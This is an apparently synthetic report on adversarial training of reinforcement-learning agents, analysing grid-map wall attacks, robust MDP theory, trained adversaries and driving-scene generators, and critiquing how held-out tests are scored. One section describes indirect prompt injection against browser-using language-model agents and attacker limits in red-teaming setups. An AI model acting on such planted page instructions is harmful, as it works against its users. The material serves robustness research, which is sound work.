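# Adversarial training of reinforcement-learning agents on attack-generated environments, and testing them on held-out attacks

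## What an environment attack is and what retraining against it aims at

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned the reward more likely. Such agents control simulated robots, play Go and operate web browsers. They often do well in the environment they trained in but fail when somebody changes it slightly.

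An environment attack is a deliberate change to the world the agent acts in, such as an obstacle on a map or a notice on a web page, that makes the agent fail at a task it could still do. The common remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer collects such changes, trains the agent further on them, and then tests it on changes that were not used in training. The main difficulty of the subject is telling whether a good test result means that the agent has become robust or that it has learned what attacks from one particular source tend to do.

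### The agent and its map

In their survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning, Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) use the standard small example of a robot looking for an object on a grid map. Such a map might have three rows and five columns, with S marking the start, T the target and # an obstacle.

```
original environment      attack environment
     . . . . .                 . . . . .
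     S . . . T                 S . # . T
     . . . . .                 . . . . .
```

The *state* is the robot's cell and what it senses in the neighbouring cells. At each step the robot chooses one of four *actions*, which are to move one cell up, down, left or right. If an obstacle or the edge of the map blocks the move, the robot stays where it is. Moving onto the target earns a *reward* of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move earns 0.

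The *return* is the total reward of an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, four moves straight to the right give a return of $0.9^3 = 0.729$, because the first move has $t = 0$. A six-move detour through the top row gives $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and a robot that never arrives gets 0.

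A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action $a$ in a state $s$. In most modern systems, a neural network computes it. The *value function* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under $\pi$. For the policy "always move right", the value of the starting cell in the original environment is 0.729, and that of the cell next to the target is 1. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

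The obstacle in the second map blocks the straight route, but the robot can still reach the target in six moves. The policy "always move right" pushes against the obstacle until time runs out, and its return drops to 0. The altered map is an attack environment, and the rule, search procedure or trained adversary that produced it is an attack generator. Three obstacles in one column would block every route to the target, so failure on that map would reveal nothing about the robot. The attacks worth training on are therefore solvable, meaning that some policy can still do the task. For the same reason, many generators search for environments with high regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own.

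### A changed world and a falsified view of it

An attacker can interfere with an agent at several points, which the literature does not always distinguish. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) mainly distinguishes attacks on the observation function, which determines what the agent perceives in a given state, from attacks on the transition function, which determines what state follows an action. An observation attack alters only what the agent perceives, for example by making a sensor on the grid report an obstacle on a free cell. Schott and colleagues point out that a false observation does harm only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. An attack on the transition function changes the state itself, and so everything that comes after.

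Defences against the two kinds of attack also differ. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies a defence against false observations, in which the agent tracks all the states consistent with its history and picks the action with the best worst-case outcome over those states. This helps an agent that cannot trust its sensors, but the robot facing a real obstacle senses it correctly and its policy responds badly. In the paper's experiments, on grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, training on adversarial data with an ordinary learning target did about as well as standard training. Results for one kind of attack need checking before they are applied to the other.

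An action attack alters the agent's action before it takes effect, as when a car's controller chooses a steering angle and the wheels turn by a slightly different one. The survey classifies this as a change in dynamics, since the world appears to respond differently to the agent's actions. It still differs from an environment attack because the attacker has to get between the agent and its controls. A reward attack changes the training signal, for instance from +1 to −1 in an example from Lei and colleagues. It corrupts what the agent learns, but it cannot make an already trained agent fail, because the agent no longer uses the reward function.

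Lei and colleagues also speak of "environmental" attacks, but describe them as changing the agent's perception, for example by falsely inserting a car. This report calls a phantom car in the sensor feed an observation attack, and a real car that somebody parks in the road an environment attack. The real car is a practical concern because, as *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes, an attack on the dynamics needs no electronic tampering with sensors or controllers.

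### Opponents and web pages as environment

An agent's environment is everything the agent does not control, including other players. In a two-player game, the next position depends on both players' moves. If the opponent follows a fixed policy, its moves become part of the transition function, so the agent acts and then receives a new state that already reflects the opponent's move.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) applies the same reduction to the attacker. Holding the victim fixed turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem that the attacker can solve by reinforcement learning. The attacker cannot edit the victim's observations and can only move its own body in a shared simulator. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. The trained adversary falls over, never stands up, and wins 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal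 opponent. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a typical starting position, the runner won 99% of the time against the same adversary. The adversary had hardly blocked the runner, which lost because of how it reacted to an unusual sight. This is a borderline case because the attack works through what the victim sees, but it belongs with environment attacks because the attacker changes the world and the victim sees that change accurately.

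Text on a web page can act on an agent much as an obstacle acts on a robot. For a language-model agent that operates a browser, the actions are clicks and form entries, and the page is a large part of the state. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AdvSim2Real* that third parties write these pages, and that the agent cannot protect itself by ignoring them because they also hold the values and buttons it needs for the task. An instruction that an attacker plants in a page (an indirect prompt injection) is part of the page for anyone who opens it. The survey *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) calls attacks through pages, emails and documents "environment injection", and warns that one such page can also affect other agents that rely on summaries from the agent that read it. Planted text usually harms only an agent that follows it, whereas an obstacle stops any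 robot that walks into it.

### What a threat model has to fix

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which defines the attacks the claim covers. The threat model must specify what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the agent.

Hashmi and colleagues define the attacker's limits unusually explicitly. Their attacker is a page author who may insert one notice per run, on a page after the first. The evaluation allows the attacker at most eleven calls, each capped at 256 tokens of output. The attacker sees the current page and the action the agent has just selected, and may choose when to insert the notice. It may not change the user's goal or the agent's instructions. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains an automated attacker, likewise confines edits to a designated place, such as the body of an email, a region of a web page or the text a function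 returns. Its attacker's reward depends on both staying within those limits and succeeding.

The size of a change is harder to quantify for environments than for images, where researchers can use the distance between pixel values. One study may count obstacles, another may give a range for floor friction, and a third may count tokens. These measures cannot be converted into one another, so readers cannot compare claims of being "robust to small changes" across studies.

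A white-box attacker has the agent's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only watch its behaviour. Gleave and colleagues allow the attacker unlimited queries of the victim's actions but no access to its weights. They also assume that the victim stays fixed, reasoning that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. An adaptive attacker searches or trains against the retrained agent itself and so, unlike an attacker using a list of attacks drawn up beforehand, can look for weaknesses that retraining left behind or created.

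### The objective and its substitute

Let $E$ be the set of attack environments that the threat model permits, and let $J(\pi, e)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$. The aim of adversarial training is then

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \min_{e \in E} \; J(\pi, e)$$

The objective is to choose the policy whose lowest expected return over the permitted environments is highest. This is the objective of robust Markov decision processes, the mathematical theory of acting under uncertain dynamics, and *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states it compactly.

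Suppose the attacker on the small map may put one obstacle on any cell except S and T. That makes 13 attack environments.

| Policy | No obstacle | Obstacle in middle row | Obstacle in top row | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move right | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Always go round by the top row | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Go straight, sidestep an obstacle | 0.729 | 0.59 | 0.729 | 0.59 |

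The sidestepping policy wins, and no policy can beat its lowest figure, because the shortest route takes six moves once an obstacle stands in the middle row. This policy depends on the robot sensing the obstacle. An agent can't see friction in that way and may have to infer it from the results of its first steps. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), shows that the best robust policy may need memory, because early transitions can reveal which environment the adversary has chosen.

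Thirteen maps are easy to check one by one, but ten obstacles on a 20-by-20 grid already allow more than $10^{19}$ layouts. No efficient general method is known either. Grand-Clément proves that even for one fixed policy, deciding whether the worst-case return falls below a given number can be NP-hard. In the proof, a single state gives a reward, and the adversary sets the transition probabilities along the links of a network to keep the agent away from that state as long as possible. The worst-case return reaches its theoretical lower bound exactly when the network contains a closed tour that visits every node once, and finding such a tour is a classic hard problem.

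The problem becomes tractable if the adversary can choose the transitions out of each state independently of all the others, an assumption called rectangularity. But if a floor is equally slippery everywhere, an adversary that can vary the slipperiness from step to step is much stronger than the real threat. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that allowing independent changes for every state and action usually leads to overcautious policies. In their grid world, with a rather large set of permitted changes, the classical robust solution avoids the path to the goal.

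Practice therefore gives up the exact minimum. An attack generator supplies some set $G$ of attack environments from within $E$, and the agent trains on those, often on their average. For any policy,

$$\min_{e \in G} J(\pi, e) \;\geq\; \min_{e \in E} J(\pi, e)$$

so the worst result on the generator's attacks can only flatter the agent. Training pushes up the left-hand side, and nothing forces the right-hand side to follow. Imagine a generator that places obstacles only in the middle row of the small map. The top-row policy and the sidestepping policy then both score 0.59 on every attack, and training on those attacks alone gives no reason to prefer the second. Yet one obstacle in the top row reduces the first to 0. Most of the trouble with adversarial training comes from this gap between what a generator produces and what the threat model permits.

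The method came from image classification. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) framed it as a min-max problem over small pixel changes and treated each known attack as an approximate solution to the inner maximization. They acknowledged that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst case, but gradient searches from 100,000 random starting points per image ended at very similar losses, which gave them some reassurance. A layout of obstacles or a sentence on a page has no such smooth loss surface to search. In reinforcement learning, the effects of a change also compound over an episode, and too strong an attack can remove the reward the agent would learn from. Schott and colleagues describe a narrow bridge on the only route to the goal, where an attacker who fully corrupts the dynamics makes crossing virtually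 impossible even with unlimited training.

### The procedure in four steps

In *Gradient Band-based Adversarial Training for Generalized Attack Immunity of A3C Path Finding*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2018) apply the procedure in about its simplest form to a robot on grid maps.

1. Generate attack environments from the original one. Chen and colleagues add obstacles that leave a way through to the target.
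2. Run the trained agent on each and keep those that make it fail by a criterion fixed in advance. Theirs is that the robot misses the target or takes longer than a set time. The share that make it fail is the attack success rate.
3. Retrain the agent on some or all of the attacks that worked. They use a single one.
4. Test the retrained agent on held-out attacks, which played no part in training or in the choice of settings. They use all the remaining attacks that had worked in step 2.

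A full test also measures clean performance, the agent's results in the original, unattacked environment, because retraining can damage it. The value of a good score in step 4 depends on how much the held-out attacks differ from the training ones, which can range from another map by the same generator to an entirely new attacker. Step 2 selects attacks by their effect on the agent before retraining, so a test set built this way contains attacks that exploit the old agent's weaknesses but may contain none that exploit the retrained agent's.

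## One complete run on grid maps: retrain on one attack, test on the rest

The 2018 experiment by Chen and colleagues goes through the whole procedure on maps small enough to count by hand. Its main result is that an agent retrained on one altered map coped with about 95% of the other alterations of that map. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because later work changes more of the environment and retrains on more attacks. For example, *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) rearranges the objects around an agent, then combines supervised learning with further training on the altered starting states.

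### A robot that has learned one map

Chen and colleagues trained their robot with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which Mnih, Badia and colleagues introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In A3C, several copies of the agent practise in parallel while a network learns a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the value function (the critic). Training makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic estimated.

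Each map is a square grid with randomly placed obstacles, a start and a destination. The robot perceives only its current cell, the directions open to it and whether it has arrived. Since it never sees the map from above, Chen and colleagues argued that the faint pixel changes used against image classifiers would not work, and they looked for physical obstacles that would.

They found that one short wall in the right place was often enough to keep the robot from arriving, or to make it take ten to several hundred times as long as before. A robot using Q-learning, an older algorithm that learns a value for every action in every cell, got round the wall, which is evidence that the map was still solvable. It is weaker evidence that Q-learning is more robust, because that robot may well have learned on the map with the wall already in place.

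A single wall probably did so much damage partly because the robot had trained on one map, with one start and one destination. In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) trained a variant of A3C in simulated mazes and varied the start, the goal and the layout separately. With all three fixed, the agent only had to find the shortest path during training and repeat it in the test, which it did almost perfectly. Agents trained on 1,000 random mazes and tested on 100 new ones showed no sign of using what they had just seen of a maze to get back to the goal faster.

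An agent that senses very little has even less information to guide it on a new map. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), an agent trained on 128 mazes while seeing only its own position. It memorised its routes through them and did no better on new mazes than before training. A robot that has learned one route has little useful experience of the cells beside it, which it must use when a wall blocks that route.

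### From the value map to a wall

The generator needs the trained agent's value estimates, so this is a white-box attack. Chen and colleagues noticed that the walls that worked lay along a strip of the map where the estimated value rose fastest. They turned the observation into a procedure:

1. Read the critic's value $V(x,y)$ for every cell. It is lowest near the start and near obstacles, and highest near the destination.
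2. Follow the steepest rise. They turn the surface upside down, $V_{\text{new}} = V_{\max} - V$, and run gradient descent on it. Each step moves the point by $-\alpha\,\partial V_{\text{new}}/\partial x$ and $-\alpha\,\partial V_{\text{new}}/\partial y$, with the step sizes $\alpha$ chosen to lower the value as far as possible. The descent stops when a step gains less than a set threshold.
3. Fit a polynomial $y = a_0 + a_1x + \dots + a_kx^k$ through the visited points by least squares.
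4. Widen the curve into a band. On each side, find the obstacle edge nearest to the curve and shift a copy of the curve until it passes through that edge. If one side has no obstacles, the boundary of the map supplies the limit there.
5. Pick a row or a column and build a wall across the band along it.

Chen and colleagues call the strip the gradient band. Going through the rows and columns of an $N \times N$ map gives $2(N-1)$ candidate walls, which is 18 for a 10-by-10 map and 198 for a 100-by-100 map.

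Two checks are missing at this stage. The first is a comparison with randomly placed walls. Without it, a high success rate does not show that the band matters, because ordinary obstacles can also do a lot of harm. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) blocked cells at regular intervals, without searching for weak points. An agent trained with PPO, another common algorithm, lost 50% of its performance, and further training quickly restored it.

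Chen and colleagues also do not report running a shortest-path search on every candidate map to confirm that a route remained. They say that the walls leave a way around and give the Q-learning run as an example. A map with no route to the goal would count as a successful attack, and the agent would still fail on it after any amount of retraining.

### When an attack counts as successful

An attack succeeds if the robot fails to arrive or arrives too late. Chen and colleagues combine the two conditions in one score:

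$$F = w_1 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(T - \varepsilon) + w_2 \cdot d$$

$T$ is the time the robot takes, and $\varepsilon$ is the longest time that still counts as normal. $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so a run within the time limit adds nothing. $d$ is the straight-line distance from the cell where the robot ended up to its destination. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ add up to 1, and $w_2$ is larger because never arriving is worse than arriving late. An attack counts as valid if $F > 0$.

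The paper does not state the weights, but its sample scores for late arrivals fit $w_1 = 0.25$, $w_2 = 0.75$ and a limit of 30 seconds. On one 20-by-20 map, a robot that arrived after 109 seconds scored $0.25 \times 79 = 19.75$. On another version of that map, the robot stopped eight cells short and never arrived, and scored $0.75 \times 8 = 6.00$. The score can therefore rank a slow success as worse than a failure, which the weights were meant to prevent. This happens because the formula adds seconds to cells, and the larger weight does not make up for the difference in units.

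This does not affect the main results, which depend only on whether $F$ is zero. But the time limit does, because it is set in seconds on a particular desktop computer. On a faster machine, a robot that arrived late could take the same route and arrive on time. A limit on the number of moves would have avoided this.

### Results by map size

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 random maps at each of ten sizes, from 10 by 10 to 100 by 100. They ran the four-step procedure on each map, picking the training attack at random from the candidates with $F > 0$.

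"Generation precision" is the share of candidates that beat the first agent, which is the attack success rate before retraining. "Immune precision" is the share of valid attacks that no longer work on the retrained agent. The last two columns give the retraining time for the paper's method, which uses one attack map, and for conventional adversarial training, which uses many.

| Map size | Candidate walls | Generation precision | Immune precision | One attack map (s) | Conventional (s) |
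|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 18 | 94.44% | 98.64% | 256 | 984 |
| 20 × 20 | 38 | 96.59% | 97.22% | 501 | 2,832 |
| 30 × 30 | 58 | 94.83% | 96.36% | 548 | 4,249 |
| 40 × 40 | 78 | 95.15% | 95.67% | 705 | 7,163 |
| 50 × 50 | 98 | 94.90% | 95.70% | 770 | 7,818 |
| 60 × 60 | 118 | 93.22% | 94.55% | 926 | 11,624 |
| 70 × 70 | 138 | 93.48% | 93.02% | 982 | 14,687 |
| 80 × 80 | 158 | 92.77% | 94.17% | 1,141 | 19,803 |
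| 90 × 90 | 178 | 92.70% | 94.05% | 1,302 | 25,728 |
| 100 × 100 | 198 | 91.91% | 93.89% | 1,456 | 32,259 |

Immune precision falls from 98.64% on the smallest maps to 93.89% on the largest. Chen and colleagues give 93.89% as the lowest value in their abstract and conclusion, but their table has 93.02% at 70 by 70. In *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020) misstate the attack's minimum success rate as 99.91% instead of the original 91.91%.

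Chen and colleagues compare three defences and report averages of 95.50% for retraining on one attack map, 96.54% for conventional adversarial training and 83.67% for gradient regularisation. The ten values in the table for retraining on one map actually average 95.33%. Gradient regularisation, which comes from image classification, penalises a network whose output changes a lot when its input changes slightly. Its weaker result is not surprising, since adding a wall changes what the robot senses by more than a slight amount.

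The argument for using a single attack map is therefore that it saves time. On 100 by 100 maps, retraining took 1,456 seconds, compared with 32,259 for the conventional method, a factor of 22. On 10 by 10 maps, the factor was just under 4. Immune precision was about one percentage point lower, which means that 4.5% of attacks still worked instead of 3.5%. Whether the time saved justifies this depends on how serious a failure would be, and Chen and colleagues are probably too quick to call their method the best of the three.

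### Counting one map by hand

Chen and colleagues describe the failures on one 20-by-20 map in enough detail to reconstruct the whole count. The generator produced 38 candidate walls, two of which did not hinder the original agent, leaving 36 valid attacks. Chen and colleagues retrained the agent on one of these, and one of the other 35 still defeated it.

The natural test score is the share of the 35 unseen attacks that the agent withstood:

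$$\frac{34}{35} = 97.14\%$$

The paper's formula is different. It divides the number of attacks that no longer work by the number of all valid attacks, and the attack used for training is one of those. If the agent has learned to handle its training map, the result is

$$\frac{35}{36} = 97.22\%$$

This is the figure in the table for 20-by-20 maps. The difference of 0.08 points is trivial, and it is even smaller for larger maps. But the formula counts an attack the agent trained on as a success, which would inflate the score badly if there were few attacks or if a large share of them were used for training. For example, if the agent had trained on half of the 36 attacks and learned all of those but only half of the rest, the formula would give 75%, while the held-out score would be 50%.

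Several entries in the table also match fractions from a single map, which should rarely happen if they are averages over 1,000 maps. At 30 by 30, 55 valid attacks out of 58 candidates gives 94.83%, and 53 withstood out of those 55 gives 96.36%, both of which are the published figures. The same happens at 50 by 50 (93 of 98, then 89 of 93), at 60 by 60 (110 of 118, then 104 of 110) and at 70 by 70 (129 of 138, then 120 of 129). For any one entry, the chance of such a match to two decimal places is about one in a hundred.

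The retraining times also make it doubtful that every method used 1,000 maps per size. If the listed times are for one map each, conventional adversarial training on all 10,000 maps would have taken about 127 million seconds, or four years, on the one desktop computer the paper describes. Chen and colleagues plot results for 1,000 maps at each size but do not say how many maps the conventional method used. It seems likely that some of the published averages come from far fewer maps than the text suggests, possibly one. That would make the small differences between methods and sizes less reliable.

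### Where attacks failed and where they survived

Chen and colleagues report that walls close to the start or the destination tended not to hinder the original agent, but they don't explain why. Near the destination, the agent may have had few moves left in which to go wrong.

The attacks that still worked after retraining were mostly in places where the original map already had many obstacles on the gradient band. There was one on the 20-by-20 map discussed above and three on a 40-by-40 map. A wall among dense obstacles leaves fewer ways round, so the detour is probably longer and less like the one the robot learned on its training map. The pattern comes from only a few inspected maps, but a developer testing a retrained agent could start by checking crowded parts of the band. It also suggests that training on a wall from a crowded part might work better than training on one picked at random,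 though Chen and colleagues did not vary the choice of wall.

### How general the immunity is

The experiment supports a narrower claim than "generalized attack immunity", which is how Chen and colleagues describe the result. They write it as "1:N", meaning one training attack against N others. The training and test attacks share a map, start and destination. They come from the same generator and all lie across the same band, which the generator computed from the agent before retraining. Many are near-duplicates, since walls in neighbouring rows differ by a cell or two, and 35 attacks would leave a wide margin of error even if they were independent.

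A robot could pass this test without having learned to get round walls. Retraining might instead teach it a different route that mostly avoids the old gradient band. Walls across that band would then no longer be in its way, and it would score close to 100%. A policy that always takes the top row of a small map succeeds in the same way if the generator only ever blocks the middle row. A wall across the new route might stop the robot as easily as the first wall stopped the old agent. This would be one form of overfitting to the attack generator. Chen and colleagues do not analyse the retrained agents' routes, so their results do not show whether the agents learned a general way of handling walls or only a different route.

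Running the existing generator again on the retrained agent would separate the two. It would use the agent's new value map to fit a new curve, then build walls across the new band. Chen and colleagues did not do this, although by their own analysis the generator needs little computation, an amount that grows roughly with the square of the map's side.

The choice of test attacks also favours the new agent, because they were all selected for defeating the first agent. Some probably succeeded because of accidents in that agent's training. A second agent, trained on the original map from a different random start, might have withstood a fair number of the attacks without any adversarial training. Running the 36 valid attacks against such an agent would show how much of the 97% is due to retraining, but the paper has no such control.

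Chen and colleagues also do not report clean performance, so it is unclear whether the retrained robot still finds its way on the original map. This matters because they describe the retraining set as a single attack map, without the original. They give no figures for variation across training seeds, the random starting conditions of a training run, though each agent's result may depend on the seed and on which wall was drawn for training.

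*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) reports these measurements for a similar grid. Ahmed trained a policy shared by four robots on 8-by-8 maps and attacked what the robots perceived, so the success rates do not apply to attacks that use walls. The stronger of two defences had a clean success rate of 95.0%, against 95.8% for the undefended policy, and the gradient-based test attacks were computed on the defended policy itself. Three repetitions of the final training stage, differing only in seed, gave success rates of 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2% under the worst attack setting. This spread of almost 12 points is more than ten times the gap in the 2018 paper between the averages for training on one attack map and for conventional training.

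The experiment also doesn't test the agent on other maps. Retraining is specific to each map, so a new map needs a new agent. There is little reason to expect the robot's skill to transfer, since that kind of transfer has been hard to get even from much larger training sets. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a sizeable gap between performance on training mazes and on new ones, even though its agents trained on 20,000 mazes and could see a 9-by-9 patch around themselves.

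The group's later papers are somewhat more cautious, though not consistently. Their survey *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) repeats the claim of "1:N" immunity, but on the same page it cites a finding from image classification that new adversarial examples can still fool a network however many it was trained on. *Adversarial retraining attack of asynchronous advantage actor-critic based pathfinding* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shifts the emphasis to the attack. Walls with an average length of 2.95 units succeed 95% of the time, and they do harm by forcing the robot into a long retraining before it can find its way again. Retraining, which the 2018 paper had proposed as the defence, is therefore part of the harm in the 2021 paper, and the abstract mentions only suggestions for a defence.

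## Producing attack environments that are hard but solvable

The wall generator of Chen and colleagues needs a grid map and the value estimates of the agent it attacks. Developers of other agents can search over layouts, train a second agent to interfere with the first, follow the critic's gradient or, in a driving simulator, reroute the surrounding cars. These generators need different inputs and miss different failures. If any of them selects only for low returns, it will eventually produce environments in which no agent could do well, and training on those can make the agent worse.

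### Searching over layouts

The simplest generator treats the agent as a black box, so it needs only a simulator and the agent's returns. It makes some random layouts, runs the agent several times on each, keeps the layouts with the lowest average return, changes them slightly and repeats the process with the changed layouts.

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tested agents that navigate 3D mazes from a first-person view. Such agents had recently matched humans on average over randomly generated mazes. Ruderman and colleagues optimised the structure of the maze and found mazes in which the agents never reached the goal, some of them surprisingly simple. Simple mazes make good attacks because it is easy to see that they can be solved. DeepMind (2019) cites the result as evidence that adversarial testing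 can reveal behaviour that a random test set would give no reason to expect.

The failures also transferred between agents, even those with very different architectures. An attacker could therefore find mazes that defeat its own agent and use them against someone else's. Transfer also suggests that the failures come partly from what the agents share, such as their training mazes, and not only from chance events in a single training run. If so, attacks found on the old agent are more likely to be relevant to the retrained one.

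The main practical limit is the number of episodes. A search that tries 1,000 layouts per round, with ten runs on each, uses 200,000 episodes in 20 rounds. This is easy in a fast simulator but infeasible on a real robot. A predictor trained on past failures can reduce the number by choosing which layouts to run. Running each layout fewer times also reduces it, but risks mistaking chance failures for attacks. Suppose an agent reaches the goal 90% of the time on every layout. One run on each of 1,000 layouts will produce about 100 apparent attacks, all due to chance. Rerunning those 100 with fresh random seeds leaves about ten, and a third run leaves about one.

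Searches that proceed by small changes can also get stuck, because moving a wall often has no effect until it closes a passage, when the effect is very large. *Learning to Design Games* (2017) sets up maze design as a contest in which the agent tries to cross the grid in as few steps as possible and the environment arranges walls to maximise that number. It also tests "soft" walls, which block the agent only with some probability. These make the problem continuous and so easier to optimise, but they are less realistic than walls that always block. Unless some constraint keeps a route open, the environment's best move in this contest is to wall off the exit, which makes the maze impossible to solve.

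### Training an adversary

A layout search fixes the attack before the episode begins. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) instead trained a second agent that interferes at every step. The tasks used standard simulated robots, such as a pole balancing on a cart and a two-legged walker, and the adversary could push on preset points, such as the walker's feet. Both agents see the same state and act at the same time, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the first agent's.

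Training alternates between the two:

1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and train the agent for a set number of updates while the adversary pushes.
2. Hold the agent's policy fixed and train the adversary for a set number of updates.
3. Repeat until neither changes much.

The alternation matters because, as Pinto and colleagues point out, an agent that trains against a fixed adversary could overfit to that adversary's actions. The adversaries learned some sensible tactics. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up to keep the pole up and might run out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm because the cart could have slowed down.

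Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method and report that adversarial training outperforms ordinary training even when no adversary is present. Its average return was higher on the four harder tasks, but its best single policy scored higher on only two of them. The best running robot scored 5,444 with adversarial training and 5,093 with ordinary training, and the best walker scored 5,854 and 5,418. The best hopping and swimming robots scored slightly lower with adversarial training (3,590 against 3,614, and 354 against 358).

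Pinto and colleagues also tested the agents after changing the robots' mass and the floor's friction, which the adversary had never changed. The adversarially trained agents did better than the others in most combinations of mass and friction. Pinto and colleagues had predicted this, arguing that a heavier body or a stickier floor acts on the robot much like an extra force. The result is fairly good evidence that robustness to one kind of attack can carry over to another with similar physical effects, but much weaker evidence that an agent trained against pushes will cope with a new obstacle.

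Pinto and colleagues control difficulty by setting the maximum force the adversary can apply. They warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from doing its task. Training the adversary as well as the agent roughly doubles the work, and the developer has to retrain the adversary for each new maximum force. Alternating between training the two is also not guaranteed to reach the intended equilibrium, where neither side can improve. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes this equilibrium as typically hard to find, and tries to make it easier to find by rewarding both agents for keeping their behaviour varied. An adversary that has settled on one effective attack stops trying others, so the failures those would have caused go unnoticed.

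### Following the critic's gradient

Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do without the second agent. Their generator, like the wall generator of 2018, uses the critic of the agent under attack, but it changes the dynamics at each step instead of the map. If $x$ is what the agent currently observes and $V(x)$ the critic's estimate of its future return, the generator computes

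$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla_x V(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x V(x) \rVert}$$

This is the observation at distance $\varepsilon$ from $x$ in the direction in which the estimated return falls fastest. Schott and colleagues alter the simulator until the agent is in a state that looks like $x'$, rather than only showing $x'$ to the agent. In their highway simulator, they change the positions and speeds of the cars around the agent.

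The method requires the critic's gradient and a way to translate each network input back into something the simulator can set. This translation is easy when the inputs are the positions and speeds of nearby cars, but would be much harder with camera images.

Schott and colleagues first trained a driver in light traffic for 1 million steps. They then continued training it under attack for another 2 million, still in light traffic, and tested it in traffic twice as dense. They compared it with these agents, all of which started from the same pre-trained driver:

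- a baseline, which kept training in light traffic without attacks
- a target agent, which trained in the dense traffic itself
- an agent attacked through the gradient of its policy, which leads to states where the agent is less sure of its preferred action
- two agents with falsified observations, one for each gradient
- agents trained against a learned adversary, either the kind that Pinto and colleagues used or one based on fictitious self-play, which mixes its latest strategy with an average of its past ones

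At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the agent trained with the critic's gradient did slightly better in dense traffic than the target agent. Training with the policy gradient gave no improvement. Schott and colleagues explain that a state where the agent is unsure isn't necessarily dangerous, since several actions may be equally good there. Falsifying observations with the critic's gradient didn't help either, presumably because it taught the agent that dangerous-looking situations were harmless. Fictitious self-play helped somewhat, with agents driving 1,600 metres in dense traffic, or 2,000 when 20% of the adversary's reward came from keeping its disturbances small. In a second game, where a bird must fly through gaps between obstacles, training with the critic's gradient beat every alternative, including the target agent, once the gaps shrank from 150 to 100 units.

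The comparison with learned adversaries is not entirely fair. Schott and colleagues trained the adversary for 1 million steps and then the driver against it for 1 million, so this driver had half as much training under attack as the driver trained with their own method. They also did not alternate between training the two, except in a variant of fictitious self-play, although Pinto and colleagues had warned against a fixed adversary. Schott and colleagues' own method depends heavily on $\varepsilon$, and the results for different values come from the dense traffic. If they picked the best value from those results, the dense traffic was not strictly held out.

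Even so, the method is attractive because it needs little computation. Each attack takes one gradient computation, and trying another $\varepsilon$ means retraining only the driver. However, the gradient does not lead to situations that the critic wrongly rates as safe, which are the ones where a developer would most like to test the agent. The gradient also reflects only the immediate neighbourhood of the current state. With large disturbances, the learned adversaries did more damage because they can prepare an attack over many steps.

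### Altering the traffic in recorded scenes

Driving simulators can replay real traffic, so a generator can start from a recorded scene and change the path of one other car. In closed-loop adversarial training, or CAT, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, do this while the driver is learning. For each scene the procedure is as follows:

1. A forecasting model, trained on real traffic, proposes 32 paths for the other car and gives each a probability $P_i$.
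2. The generator looks up the agent's last five drives through the scene, with their probabilities $P_j$.
3. It scores each path by $P_i \sum_j P_j\, c_{ij}$. If path $i$ would hit drive $j$ at time step $k$, $c_{ij}$ is $0.99^k$, and otherwise it is 0.
4. The path with the highest score goes into the simulator, and the agent trains on the altered scene. Its new drive joins the stored ones.

A path scores well if a human driver could plausibly take it and following it would cause a collision with the agent. Since the scoring uses stored drives, the generator doesn't have to simulate the 32 candidate paths. The generator takes 3.3 seconds per scene, compared with 153 seconds for STRIVE, an earlier generator that refines paths by gradient descent. For 10,000 scenes, that is about nine hours instead of almost 18 days.

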